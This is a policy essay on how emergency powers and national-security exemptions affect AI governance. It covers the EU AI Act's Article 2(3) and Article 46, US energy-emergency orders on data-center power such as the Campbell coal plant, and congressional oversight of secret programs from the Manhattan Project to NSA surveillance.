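A legislature that waits for calm may never act. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs work. Both laws added checks, and probably neither would have passed when it did without a disaster. Advocates of AI regulation can reasonably fear that too much respect for procedure would make them miss a similar chance. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advises them to prepare their proposals for the period right after the midterms, before the next primaries end that chance.

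The drug laws were also years in the making. Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the industry since 1959. Legislators had mostly finished arguing about the details when the public began to demand action.

Drafting a crisis law beforehand may not be enough to make it good, judging by the PATRIOT Act and the Coronavirus Act. The Justice Department took many of the PATRIOT Act's tools from existing criminal law, and British officials had prepared a draft pandemic influenza bill after an exercise in 2016. Unlike the British draft, the drug bills had been through years of public criticism. If that is the difference, a bill drafted early but kept private is not much better than one written in a week.

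Four laws can't establish this, especially when people remember hurried laws mainly because they went wrong. It would be better to compare sections within the same act. Researchers could take several laws passed within, say, 60 days of a shock and sort their sections into those that had already been through public hearings, those that officials had already drafted privately, and those written during the crisis. For each section, they could then calculate the share of uses that courts, inspectors or prosecutors found to be misuse. Because the same legislature passed all the sections of an act in the same panic, differences among them would be better evidence of the effect of preparation than differences between countries.

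The comparison would be biased by old proposals that legislators had considered and rejected before the crisis, as they had with some of the surveillance powers that reappeared in 2001. Sections based on such proposals might do badly despite years of scrutiny, so researchers would have to separate them from proposals that Congress had not gotten to.

An AI law could eventually become an example of legislation passed at crisis speed. If an accident pushes the next Congress to pass a law based on the FRONTIER Act, comparing it with the Act's public text from July 2026 will show which sections existed before the accident and which ones legislators added in the rush.

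## National-security exemptions in AI law

If a law has a standing exemption for security work, officials don't need to suspend its checks on that work in a crisis, so nobody has to declare or renew an emergency or hold a vote. An agency only has to treat its work as a matter of national security.

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the US rules for federal agencies all contain national-security exemptions. These exemptions can come to cover more projects without anyone amending them. In a war, governments give armies and intelligence agencies more work, and more of that work now involves AI. Each new project starts outside the ordinary rules and stays there after the war if the agency keeps it going.

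### The EU exemption after the 2026 amendments

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only military systems. Later that year, the member states' governments began to widen the exemption. ECNL (2022), a European legal nonprofit, noted that the governments' compromise text also excluded systems for national security.

Article 2(3) of the final EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI systems in so far as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Private contractors qualify as well as public bodies. Because the exemption depends on use, the same system can be exempt for one customer and regulated for another. The act doesn't define national security, and an agency that relies on the exemption doesn't have to tell anyone.

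In July 2026 the EU amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which left this exemption unchanged. The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for policing, border control and hiring. Those rules were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

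Lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. But for 16 months, the delay leaves police forces almost as free of those rules as armies are. The act's outright bans, most of which took effect in February 2025, still apply to police but not to armies.

### Article 46, an exception with conditions

The EU AI Act requires a provider to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system against the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* describes an exception that allows a national regulator to let a specific system into use before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key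 industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for "a limited period" while the provider finishes the assessment, but the article sets no maximum.

Article 46 postpones proof of compliance, but the requirements still apply, and the regulator must conclude that the system meets them. The regulator then informs the Commission and the other member states of the permission. If none of them objects within 15 days, the permission stands. Otherwise, the Commission decides whether the regulator must withdraw it.

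In an urgent case, the police may start using a system without permission, provided they ask for it during the use or soon afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. That may be difficult in practice, since officers will still remember whom they questioned after they delete a list of suspects.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act requires a named system, a reason, a decision by an outside body and a time limit, while Article 2(3) requires none of these. An official investigating a suspected terrorist plot may be able to choose between them. If the official calls it a matter of public security, Article 46 applies, but if the official calls it a matter of national security, the act does not apply at all. The choice will matter more from December 2027, when the requirements behind most conformity assessments take effect, because until then Article 46 has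 little to postpone.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius in 2024. A government that joins need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" (Council of Europe, 2024), but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defense at all.

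The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says the treaty's defense wording comes from the organization's founding statute. It also narrows the security exemption by requiring that any security measure that interferes with human rights have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, and by keeping ordinary policing within the treaty unless national security is at stake. The treaty exempts activities "related to" national security, which is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively", but the act's exemption has no comparable condition about human rights. That difference matters less because EU governments have the same human rights obligations under other treaties.

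The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026 the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU that May. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so a contractor exempt under the act would probably be exempt under the convention too.

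### US rules for federal agencies

The United States has no general AI statute. Its nearest equivalent is a set of memos from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies. Two April 2025 memos replaced the Biden administration's rules on using and buying AI and exempt national security systems, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. Other agencies must take extra care with "high-impact AI", which the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) defines by its potential effect on Americans' rights or safety.

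Agencies must also list their uses of AI in an inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells them to lean toward reporting a use when they are unsure. But the guidance excludes any AI in a national security system or within the intelligence community. A federal information-security law defines national security systems to include those used for intelligence, weapons and commanding troops, and those that hold classified information. It leaves out systems for routine business such as payroll. Agencies generally decide which of their own systems meet this definition.

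OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which governs purchases of language models, expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise. A similar expiry date on a national-security exemption would make someone justify the exemption again.

National security systems have their own rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* requires the secretary of war to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and requires an annual review of the directive.

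### One model, two customers

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model to businesses across the EU and to one country's defense ministry. The ministry adapts it to recognize faces in drone footage and later lends the adapted system to the police.

| Use | Developer's duties under the AI Act | User's duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A business uses the model | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Apply, depending on the use |
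| The ministry uses the same model for military planning | Duties for the model still apply | None |
| The ministry uses a version built only for it | None for the system; less clear for the underlying model | None |
| The police borrow the ministry's system | Possibly a duty to help the police comply | Apply |

The developer keeps its duties even when it sells to a ministry, because the act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that people build with them. It must document the model and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate the risks and report serious incidents. Article 2(3) exempts only "AI systems", whereas the act's exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models", so lawmakers apparently left models out of Article 2(3) on purpose.

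Incident reporting may not work well, though, because a developer without access to its deployed model might never learn of a serious incident on a classified network. Anthropic showed in its California case that it cannot access a model once the US military has deployed it.

The ministry is exempt from the act's bans as well as its paperwork. If it switches to a commercial product that the developer also sells to civilians, the product must comply with the act, but the ministry's use of it remains exempt. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, thought that companies supplying both markets would have to develop at least two types of system, one compliant and one not. That seems too strong, because a company can lawfully sell a compliant system to both. It needs a second version only if the ministry wants something that the civilian rules forbid.

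Once the police borrow the system, even for a week, the act applies to it. Recital 24, part of the act's explanatory preamble, makes the new user responsible for compliance unless the system already complies. Recitals are not binding on their own, but the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) supports the same reading. The act's ban on live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions for some serious crimes, would apply immediately. The high-risk requirements would apply from December 2027, or as late as August 2030 if the police had put the system into service before December 2027 and did not significantly change its design.

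To comply, the police would need to know how the system works. The 2026 amendments help by strengthening the original provider's duties when someone else takes over legal responsibility for a system that has become high-risk. The provider must then share its documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by stating clearly at the outset that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. It is unclear whether the duties bind a supplier whose original sale was exempt.

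### The defense of exemptions

Governments defend the EU exemption partly by arguing that the EU has limited authority over security. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility" of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act also states that international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

They also argue that a public assessment of a targeting system could help an enemy defeat it. This is a good reason to keep the assessment secret, but not to skip it. The AI Act already protects police secrecy in less drastic ways. Police can register some high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database and withhold sensitive operational data from notices under Article 46.

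The remaining argument for these exemptions is that armies have their own rules. Treaties require most countries to check whether a new weapon would break the laws of war. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These are real checks, and the reviewers understand weapons better than a civilian regulator would. But they work for the organization that wants the weapon, and it can suspend some of the checks. The 2023 directive let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review for urgent military need, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can now waive any requirement that a statute does not impose.

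### Who decides what counts as national security?

Critics object that the body claiming an exemption usually decides whether it qualifies. A recent American example outside AI supports them. A 1978 labor law lets the president deny collective bargaining to agencies that work mainly on intelligence or national security. In March 2025, President Trump issued an order applying this exemption to much of the government, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency. He did not need to declare an emergency. A judge blocked part of the order, but an appeals court let it take effect while the lawsuit continued.

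The EU's Court of Justice has been less willing to defer. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered French and Belgian rules that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications. The governments argued that EU law did not apply because the rules served national security. According to Vogiatzoglou, the court held that EU law exempts only purely governmental activity, so a government that imposes duties on private companies must follow it. The court also distinguished a serious threat to national security, which must be present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder.

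Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act conflicts with this 2020 ruling because the article exempts private companies too. No court had decided the question when she wrote. The ruling rested partly on an older directive about telecom privacy, so lawmakers may have been free to give the AI Act a narrower scope. But they could not exempt governments from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in areas that other EU laws still cover. For example, EU data protection law can still apply if an intelligence agency's AI system uses personal data that an internet provider collected.

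The court allowed governments to order the mass retention of communications records during a serious threat to national security, provided that the order had a time limit and a court or independent body could review it. This in effect turned a standing power into a temporary one. In 2021, France's highest administrative court found that the terrorist threat justified retention and told the government to reassess the threat regularly. The prime minister ordered a year of retention that October and another year in 2022. The French government now has to give its reasons in public, but the practice has begun to resemble the annual renewal of national emergencies in the United States.

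Critics also fear that governments will stretch the EU exemption to cover border control or political surveillance. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that several European governments bought. In Poland, one target was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's 2019 election campaign. The episode supports the worry that officials who can define the threat themselves will stretch the definition, although Pegasus is not an AI system in the relevant sense.

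There is less evidence that developers will move work under the national-security exemption to escape regulation. Vogiatzoglou thinks that building systems solely for national security to avoid the act might not be profitable, and notes that the act's requirements are very basic, with many exceptions for law enforcement. OMB could help settle how far agencies stretch the exemptions by requiring each one to publish the number of AI uses it leaves out of its inventory, without describing them. A sudden rise during a crisis would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

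### Checks inside the exemption

National-security exemptions leave some outside checks in place. The European Convention on Human Rights covers national security, so people can challenge secret surveillance at the human rights court in Strasbourg. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorized it. The ruling came eight years after the first applicants went to the court in 2013, and several generations of AI models would now be released and replaced in that time.

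Parliamentary intelligence committees can question officials in private, and in the United States inspectors general can audit classified programs from inside an agency. Inspectors general are better suited than courts to catching problems early because they don't have to wait for a victim to find out about a program and sue. But the secretary of defense can stop an audit on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. The president can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. That September, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

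## Energy emergencies and permits for data centers

Even if a government classifies an AI system, the data center that trains it needs land, a grid connection and a lot of electricity, which usually require permits. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used emergency powers to shorten some of the reviews for those permits and to override state decisions about power plants.

### Why electricity limits AI growth

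AI chips draw power around the clock, and a developer can often build a data center faster than a utility can build the plants and lines to supply it. In July 2025 the Energy Department projected that US electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). Data centers would account for 50 gigawatts of that growth, which is the full output of about 35 large coal plants.

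The department then estimated how many hours a year demand would exceed supply. If old plants retired as announced, the figure would rise from 8.1 hours to 817. If none retired, it would still reach about 270. Keeping every old plant open would therefore cut the projected shortfall hours by about two-thirds, but they would still be more than thirty times today's level. The department did not expect grid operators to let these shortages happen. It described the gap as "unrealizable AI and data center load growth", meaning data centers that could not be supplied with power.

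A new data center and its power supply can face several checks:

| Check | Who carries it out | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | A federal agency | The project needs federal land, money or approval |
| Air permit | Usually a state or local agency | The site burns fuel, for example in gas turbines or backup generators |
| Public comment | The agency deciding on the review or permit | Before many of the larger decisions |
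| Utility regulation | A state commission | A utility wants to build or close a plant, or raise rates |

Many data centers are built on private land with private money, so they may never go through a federal environmental review. The air permit and the state utility commission matter more for these projects.

### The emergency of January 2025

Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In the White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025), he called the country's energy production and generating capacity "far too inadequate to meet our Nation's needs". In January 2026 he renewed the emergency until 20 January 2027. In his notice in the Federal Register (2026), he listed "stalling technological innovation" among the problems.

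The Interior Department, which manages much of the federal government's land, used the declaration to speed up its reviews. It used existing emergency clauses in the regulations for three laws that protect the environment, endangered species and historic sites. The most important of these laws, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. An agency writes a short environmental assessment if it expects little harm, and a full impact statement if it expects a lot.

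| Step | Ordinary time | Emergency time |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | Up to one year | About 14 days |
| Full impact statement | About two years | About 28 days |
| Public comment on an impact statement | Usually 45 days | About 10 days |

The first two rows come from Western Livestock Journal's *Interior plans to accelerate environmental reviews* and the third from E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month*. Both kinds of review shrink by about 96 percent. The comment period shrinks less, but ten days gives a local group very little time to find an expert and read a technical study. Interior did not ask for public comment on the new procedures, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Oil, gas, coal, uranium and critical minerals projects can use the procedures, but wind and solar projects cannot.

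The Department of the Interior (2025) told applicants that the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and all state and local rules still apply to fast-tracked projects. A gas plant on federal land could therefore get through Interior's review in a month and still wait much longer for its air permit. Data centers are not energy projects, so they benefit mainly when the fast track speeds up a mine, a well or a plant that supplies their power.

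### The data center order of July 2025

Trump's main order on data centers, *Executive Order 14318* (2025), does not depend on an emergency. The order, signed on 23 July 2025, cites only his general authority under the Constitution and federal law. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with chip factories and related energy projects, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

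According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*, the order tells agencies to offer loans, grants and tax incentives, and to use their existing powers to fast-track permits. It also tells them to look for types of projects they can exempt from detailed environmental review, and to presume that federal funding does not by itself make such a review necessary if it covers less than half of a project's cost.

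These measures may outlast the energy emergency, because an exemption that an agency writes into its ordinary procedures stays until someone removes it. Interior's 14-day reviews, by contrast, rest on a declaration that the president has to renew every year. A court ruling that there was no energy emergency would leave the July order untouched.

### Section 202(c)

The energy secretary has a separate emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935. The secretary can use it without a presidential declaration, either during a war or after deciding that there is an emergency because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The secretary can then order a plant to run or a utility to connect to another, "with or without notice, hearing, or report", in the words of the U.S. Code.

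Congress amended the section in 2015 because an order could force a plant to break pollution rules. An order that may conflict with an environmental law now lasts at most 90 days, and it can't require the plant to run outside the hours needed to meet the emergency. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Before each renewal, he must consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule and include the conditions that agency thinks necessary, unless they would defeat the purpose of the order.

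A company that breaks an environmental rule because it had to comply with an order faces no penalty, and its neighbors cannot sue it under that rule. This protection holds even if a court later strikes down the order. That is fair to the company, which had no choice, but it means that no one can be held responsible for the extra pollution, even when a lawsuit against the order succeeds.

Past administrations mostly used section 202(c) for storms, heat waves and wars. The Congressional Research Service counted 39 events from 2000 to October 2026, 23 of which involved the weather. The shortest order it found let Texas power plants exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days in 2023.

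### The Campbell plant, order by order

J.H. Campbell, a 1,420-megawatt coal plant in Michigan, was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, had announced the closure in 2021 and won approval from the state's utility commission and the regional grid operator. Eight days before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay open.

| Order | Issued | In force until |
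|---|---|---|
| First | 23 May 2025 | 21 August 2025 |
| Second | August 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Third | November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Fourth | 17 February 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
| Fifth | 18 May 2026 | 16 August 2026 |
| Sixth | 14 August 2026 | 14 November 2026 |
| Seventh | 13 November 2026 | 12 February 2027 |

The dates come from the Congressional Research Service and the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-16* and *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

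By the end of the seventh order, the emergency will have lasted about 630 days. That is unusual, but an earlier series of orders kept two Virginia coal units running for about as long between 2017 and 2019, while a utility built a transmission line. A clearer difference is that grid operators or utilities requested the earlier orders, while nobody appears to have requested this one. The regional operator had found no reliability problem when it approved the closure.

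*Court Strikes Down Trump Order to Keep an Aging Coal-Burning Plant Running* (Plumer, 2026) reports, from Consumers Energy's financial filing, that complying with the orders to keep the plant open had cost the company $259 million by the end of June 2026. That is roughly $650,000 a day since the planned closing date. By November the total had passed $300 million, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Canary Media reported that the company's lawyer gave the judges a much lower net cost of $43 million so far, which presumably subtracts what the plant earned by selling power. Whichever figure is used, electricity customers across the Midwest are likely to pay it, although the company had planned the closure partly to save its customers $600 million by 2040.

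The Energy Department argues that its emergency orders helped prevent blackouts during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. That may well be true of the orders that grid operators requested during the storm. Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence the Campbell plant was ever needed to prevent a blackout.

### The court's ruling and the seventh order

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first order. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what stopped an energy secretary from intervening anywhere in the country. The government's lawyer answered that an order needs substantial evidence, but conceded that "the statute is open-ended", as Utility Dive reported.

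On 11 September the D.C. Circuit struck down the order. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Pillard wrote that the secretary may act only when a risk of substantial harm calls for immediate action by his department "in particular, as opposed to by the states". States have decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century, and Michigan had planned for this closure over several years. The court added that reading "emergency" as the department did "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

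Unlike the National Emergencies Act, section 202(c) lists the kinds of shortage that count as an emergency. Neighboring provisions also give states the leading role, so the court had statutory text to interpret. Two weeks later, in the Anthropic case, a different panel of the same court accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency. The contrast suggests that legislatures should describe the emergency in the statute if they want courts to police emergency powers.

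But the ruling covered only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, and Consumers Energy kept the plant running because a later order was in force. On the day of the ruling, the department renewed its order for a coal plant in Washington state, and within two weeks it had also renewed its orders for two plants in Indiana and one in Colorado. In November it issued the seventh Campbell order.

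The court had not ordered the department to stop, and the department could try to justify a new order under the narrower test, although the headline of Daly (2026), *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, calls this defiance. After losing the case, the department asked the full court to rehear it. West Virginia and other states made the same request, arguing that the ruling had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. By mid-November, the full court had not decided, and the department had kept the plant open.

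Short orders helped it do so, because each 90-day order expired well before a court could rule on it, and the next one was already in place. The 90-day limit therefore gave little protection against a long emergency. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary renew an order against an AI model every 90 days. A court could deal with this by ruling on the renewals together, or by temporarily blocking the current order while it hears the case.

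Two bills in Congress would restrict section 202(c). One would let the department delay a plant's retirement only at the grid operator's request and only if nothing else could meet the emergency. The other would limit emergencies to those that exist now or will occur within six months. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Backup generators and the Defense Production Act

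Some section 202(c) orders treat data centers as a source of power. During the January 2026 storm, the department authorized grid operators in Texas, the mid-Atlantic and the Carolinas to call on backup generators at data centers as a last resort. Most of these generators burn diesel, and their permits usually limit how many hours they may run. An order suspends those limits for a few days. This use is close to what Congress intended in 1935. The Congressional Research Service could not determine how much the generators ran.

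The administration's use of the Defense Production Act on energy has mostly involved funding. In 2026 Trump signed determinations that made coal, natural gas, petroleum and grid equipment eligible for support under Title III. The refinery funding announced in October will support fuel production and do little for data centers. Support for transformers and other grid equipment could help more, because data centers compete with other buyers for these scarce parts. But a determination only makes funding possible, and Title III does not exempt anyone from environmental permits.

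### xAI's turbines in Memphis

A developer can also avoid a permit without any emergency. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data center in a former factory in South Memphis before the grid could supply all the power the company wanted. xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits.

The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, said turbines did not need a permit if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. xAI said its temporary turbines complied with all applicable laws. The Southern Environmental Law Center, representing the civil rights group NAACP, argued that the Clean Air Act contains no such exemption for turbines this large.

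In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the law center flew a plane over the site and counted 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, but the center's thermal images showed heat coming from 33. After a public hearing, the health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones started running. xAI said its pollution controls would make the plant the cleanest of its kind in the country. The company also ran turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators likewise treated them as temporary.

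The one-year exemption made some sense for equipment that a builder needs for a few months, but an AI developer can train and release a model within a year. The permit brought emission limits and a hearing where residents could object, but too late to affect whether the data center opened. Before that, nearby residents had to rely on an environmental group's photographs to learn how many turbines there were.

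### Do these permits protect anyone from AI?

None of these permits involves testing an AI model. An air regulator can ask how much nitrogen oxide a turbine emits, but has no authority to ask whether a model running on that turbine's power might help someone build a weapon. Shortening a review most directly harms neighbors and electricity customers.

Permit applications give outsiders early information about computing power. Suppose each AI chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A public application for a 100-megawatt site then shows that a developer is planning for about 50,000 chips, perhaps a year or more before the chips are running. A legislator or safety researcher could use that warning and ask questions on the record at a hearing. A ten-day comment period weakens this check, and an exemption from review can remove it.

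Permits also slow the growth in computing power at least somewhat, but it is much less certain that this makes anyone safer. A data center that opens a year late may train the same model with the same inadequate tests. Permits delay careful and careless developers alike, and the richest can shorten the delay by buying their own turbines. If companies respond by building abroad, American regulators and courts may find it harder to inspect the work or stop it. On this view, slow air permitting is a poor substitute for a law about AI.

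The objection is largely right about any single permit. It is weaker about delay across the whole industry, which would give evaluators and legislatures more time to catch up, if they used it. The claim about moving abroad also needs evidence. Developers consider power, access to chips and security as well as permits when they choose sites, and the United States can restrict exports of advanced chips. Researchers could test the claim by following projects that faced long permit delays and counting how many moved to another country, moved to another state, or stayed and opened later.

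Governments could also require public notice even when they shorten permit reviews. An agency could finish its review in a month and still require the developer to publish a data center's planned size, power supply and opening date at the start. The public would then lose much less information when emergency procedures cut the waiting time.

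## Secret programs and what legislatures are told

A permit application shows roughly how much computing power a developer plans to install. If the government uses that power for a classified program, almost nobody outside the program can find out what the program does. Many people inside it can't either, because of compartmentalization, the practice of telling each person only what their own task requires.

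Access to a compartment requires both a security clearance and an official's decision that the person needs the information. This limits how much a spy or careless employee can reveal, but it also limits how much anyone can notice. Someone testing a classified AI system might find that it misidentifies 3 percent of vehicles but be unable to say whether that is acceptable, because they don't know whether the military will use it to count traffic or to choose targets. Legislatures have the same problem on a larger scale, since they fund programs that most of their members know nothing about.

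### How the atomic bomb's budget got through Congress

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of World War II, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At first the War Department paid for it with money that Congress had approved under other headings. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) names two: the Army Corps of Engineers budget and an account called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised as under secretary of war. When officials needed more money, they mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session.

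By 1944 the Manhattan Project had become too expensive to keep funding from other accounts. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the science adviser Vannevar Bush met privately with a few leaders of each chamber to ask for the money and for help in hiding it and discouraging questions. Congress approved $800 million that year under the "Expediting Production" heading, and only seven or eight of its members knew what the money was for, as the reporter Catie Edmondson recounts in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator got his invitation by phone an hour before the meeting, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found that nobody asked about the item.

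Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 he began asking about the project's expenses. Stimson persuaded him to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center. The War Department also refused to let Truman's committee visit the plutonium works in Washington state. Stimson gave Truman a full account of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

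By February 1945, about 120,000 people worked on the project, and members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. Patterson told a House subcommittee in closed session that the government had spent $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several further questions. The subcommittee did not object. But Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who liked to inspect military sites himself, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson met Engel and said he did not know what the project was either.

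Patterson's solution was to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose four especially discreet members to tour the main sites. Engel and a few colleagues visited Oak Ridge, the project's Tennessee site, that spring. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that the visitors were so impressed they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking all of Groves's stories at face value.

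### What the secrecy protected

Officials wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb, speeding up their own work or sabotaging the American plants. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the secrecy's most important aim was to use the bomb with maximum surprise. Officials had some reason to fear leaks from Congress. One of the briefed congressmen apparently told a reporter about the project, and the story stayed out of the press only because Speaker Sam Rayburn appealed to the reporter's patriotism.

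The secrecy worked less well against spies. The project's declassified history records more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood, 2014). The officials who wrote that history in 1944 believed, mistakenly according to Aftergood, that they had kept foreign spies from getting any substantial information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, so by the summer of 1945 Soviet intelligence knew much more about the weapon than nearly anyone in Congress did.

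Groves made exceptions to the security rules when they hindered the project. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, despite a counterintelligence officer's warning that Oppenheimer might still have Communist ties. Groves later explained that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". He was probably right about Oppenheimer. The case still shows that the project could tolerate some security risk when its leaders saw a benefit, although they saw little benefit in letting Congress ask questions.

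Patterson's cost breakdown could have exposed an overpriced road, but it wouldn't have helped anyone judge the weapon. In late 1944, American investigators in Europe found evidence that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. That removed the original reason for hurrying, yet no congressional committee considered whether to change the project's direction, or later whether to use the bomb on a city or warn Japan first. A committee of officials, scientists and industrialists discussed the bomb's use in May 1945, but it included no sitting member of Congress, so the voters who had paid for the weapon had no representative there. Congress debated who should control atomic energy only after the war. If consulted during the war, it might well have approved everything anyway.

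### Who in Congress must be told today

Aftergood sees the Manhattan Project as the template for later secret programs, including their hidden budgets and their practice of telling Congress as little as possible. Congress has since written rules about what it must be told.

Most of the military's tightly held work goes into special access programs, which add their own access list and security rules to ordinary classification. The Pentagon acknowledges that some of these programs exist and denies or conceals others. The secretary of defense can waive the normal written report to Congress for the most sensitive ones. A separate law governs covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its own role.

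| Activity | Who in Congress learns of it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Special access program | The armed services and appropriations committees | Annual reports, and notice 30 days before a new program starts |
| Waived special access program | The chair and senior minority member of each of those committees | Usually an oral briefing |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | A written presidential finding, normally before the action begins |
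| Covert action in extraordinary circumstances | Eight leaders, known as the Gang of Eight | The same finding, but only for the party leaders in each chamber and the heads of the intelligence committees |

The president may also delay notice of a covert action, but must then inform Congress "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The executive does not need the briefed members' consent in any of these cases.

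A briefed member can ask questions, object to the president, and try to cut off the program's funding through the classified part of a spending bill. Cutting off funding is difficult because it takes votes from colleagues who may not know what they are voting on. Members usually can't consult an outside expert, and in the narrowest briefings they often can't bring their own staff. They also can't tell voters what they learned. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in congressional debate, which is why Senator Mike Gravel could read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record in 1971. But a chamber can punish a member who reveals secrets.

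Members sometimes complain publicly without revealing anything classified. Senator Mike Lee did so in 2020, after what he considered an inadequate briefing on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Edmondson thinks that the senior members of the national security committees, who get the most sensitive briefings, tend to be the most discreet.

### Two surveillance programs that cleared overseers knew about

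Defenders of secrecy say that it moves scrutiny to people with clearances instead of ending it. Two programs at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, suggest that whether this is true depends on what those people can do.

In October 2001 President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. The White House briefed a few congressional leaders. In July 2003 one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter and kept a copy in a safe. He wrote that he was not a technician or a lawyer and could not consult one, so he could not evaluate the program, much less endorse it. The warrantless interception continued for more than three years after the letter, and a court began supervising it only after *The New York Times* revealed it. The most effective objection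 before the newspaper's report came from Justice Department lawyers, who refused in 2004 to certify part of the program as legal. Bush changed the program when they threatened to resign.

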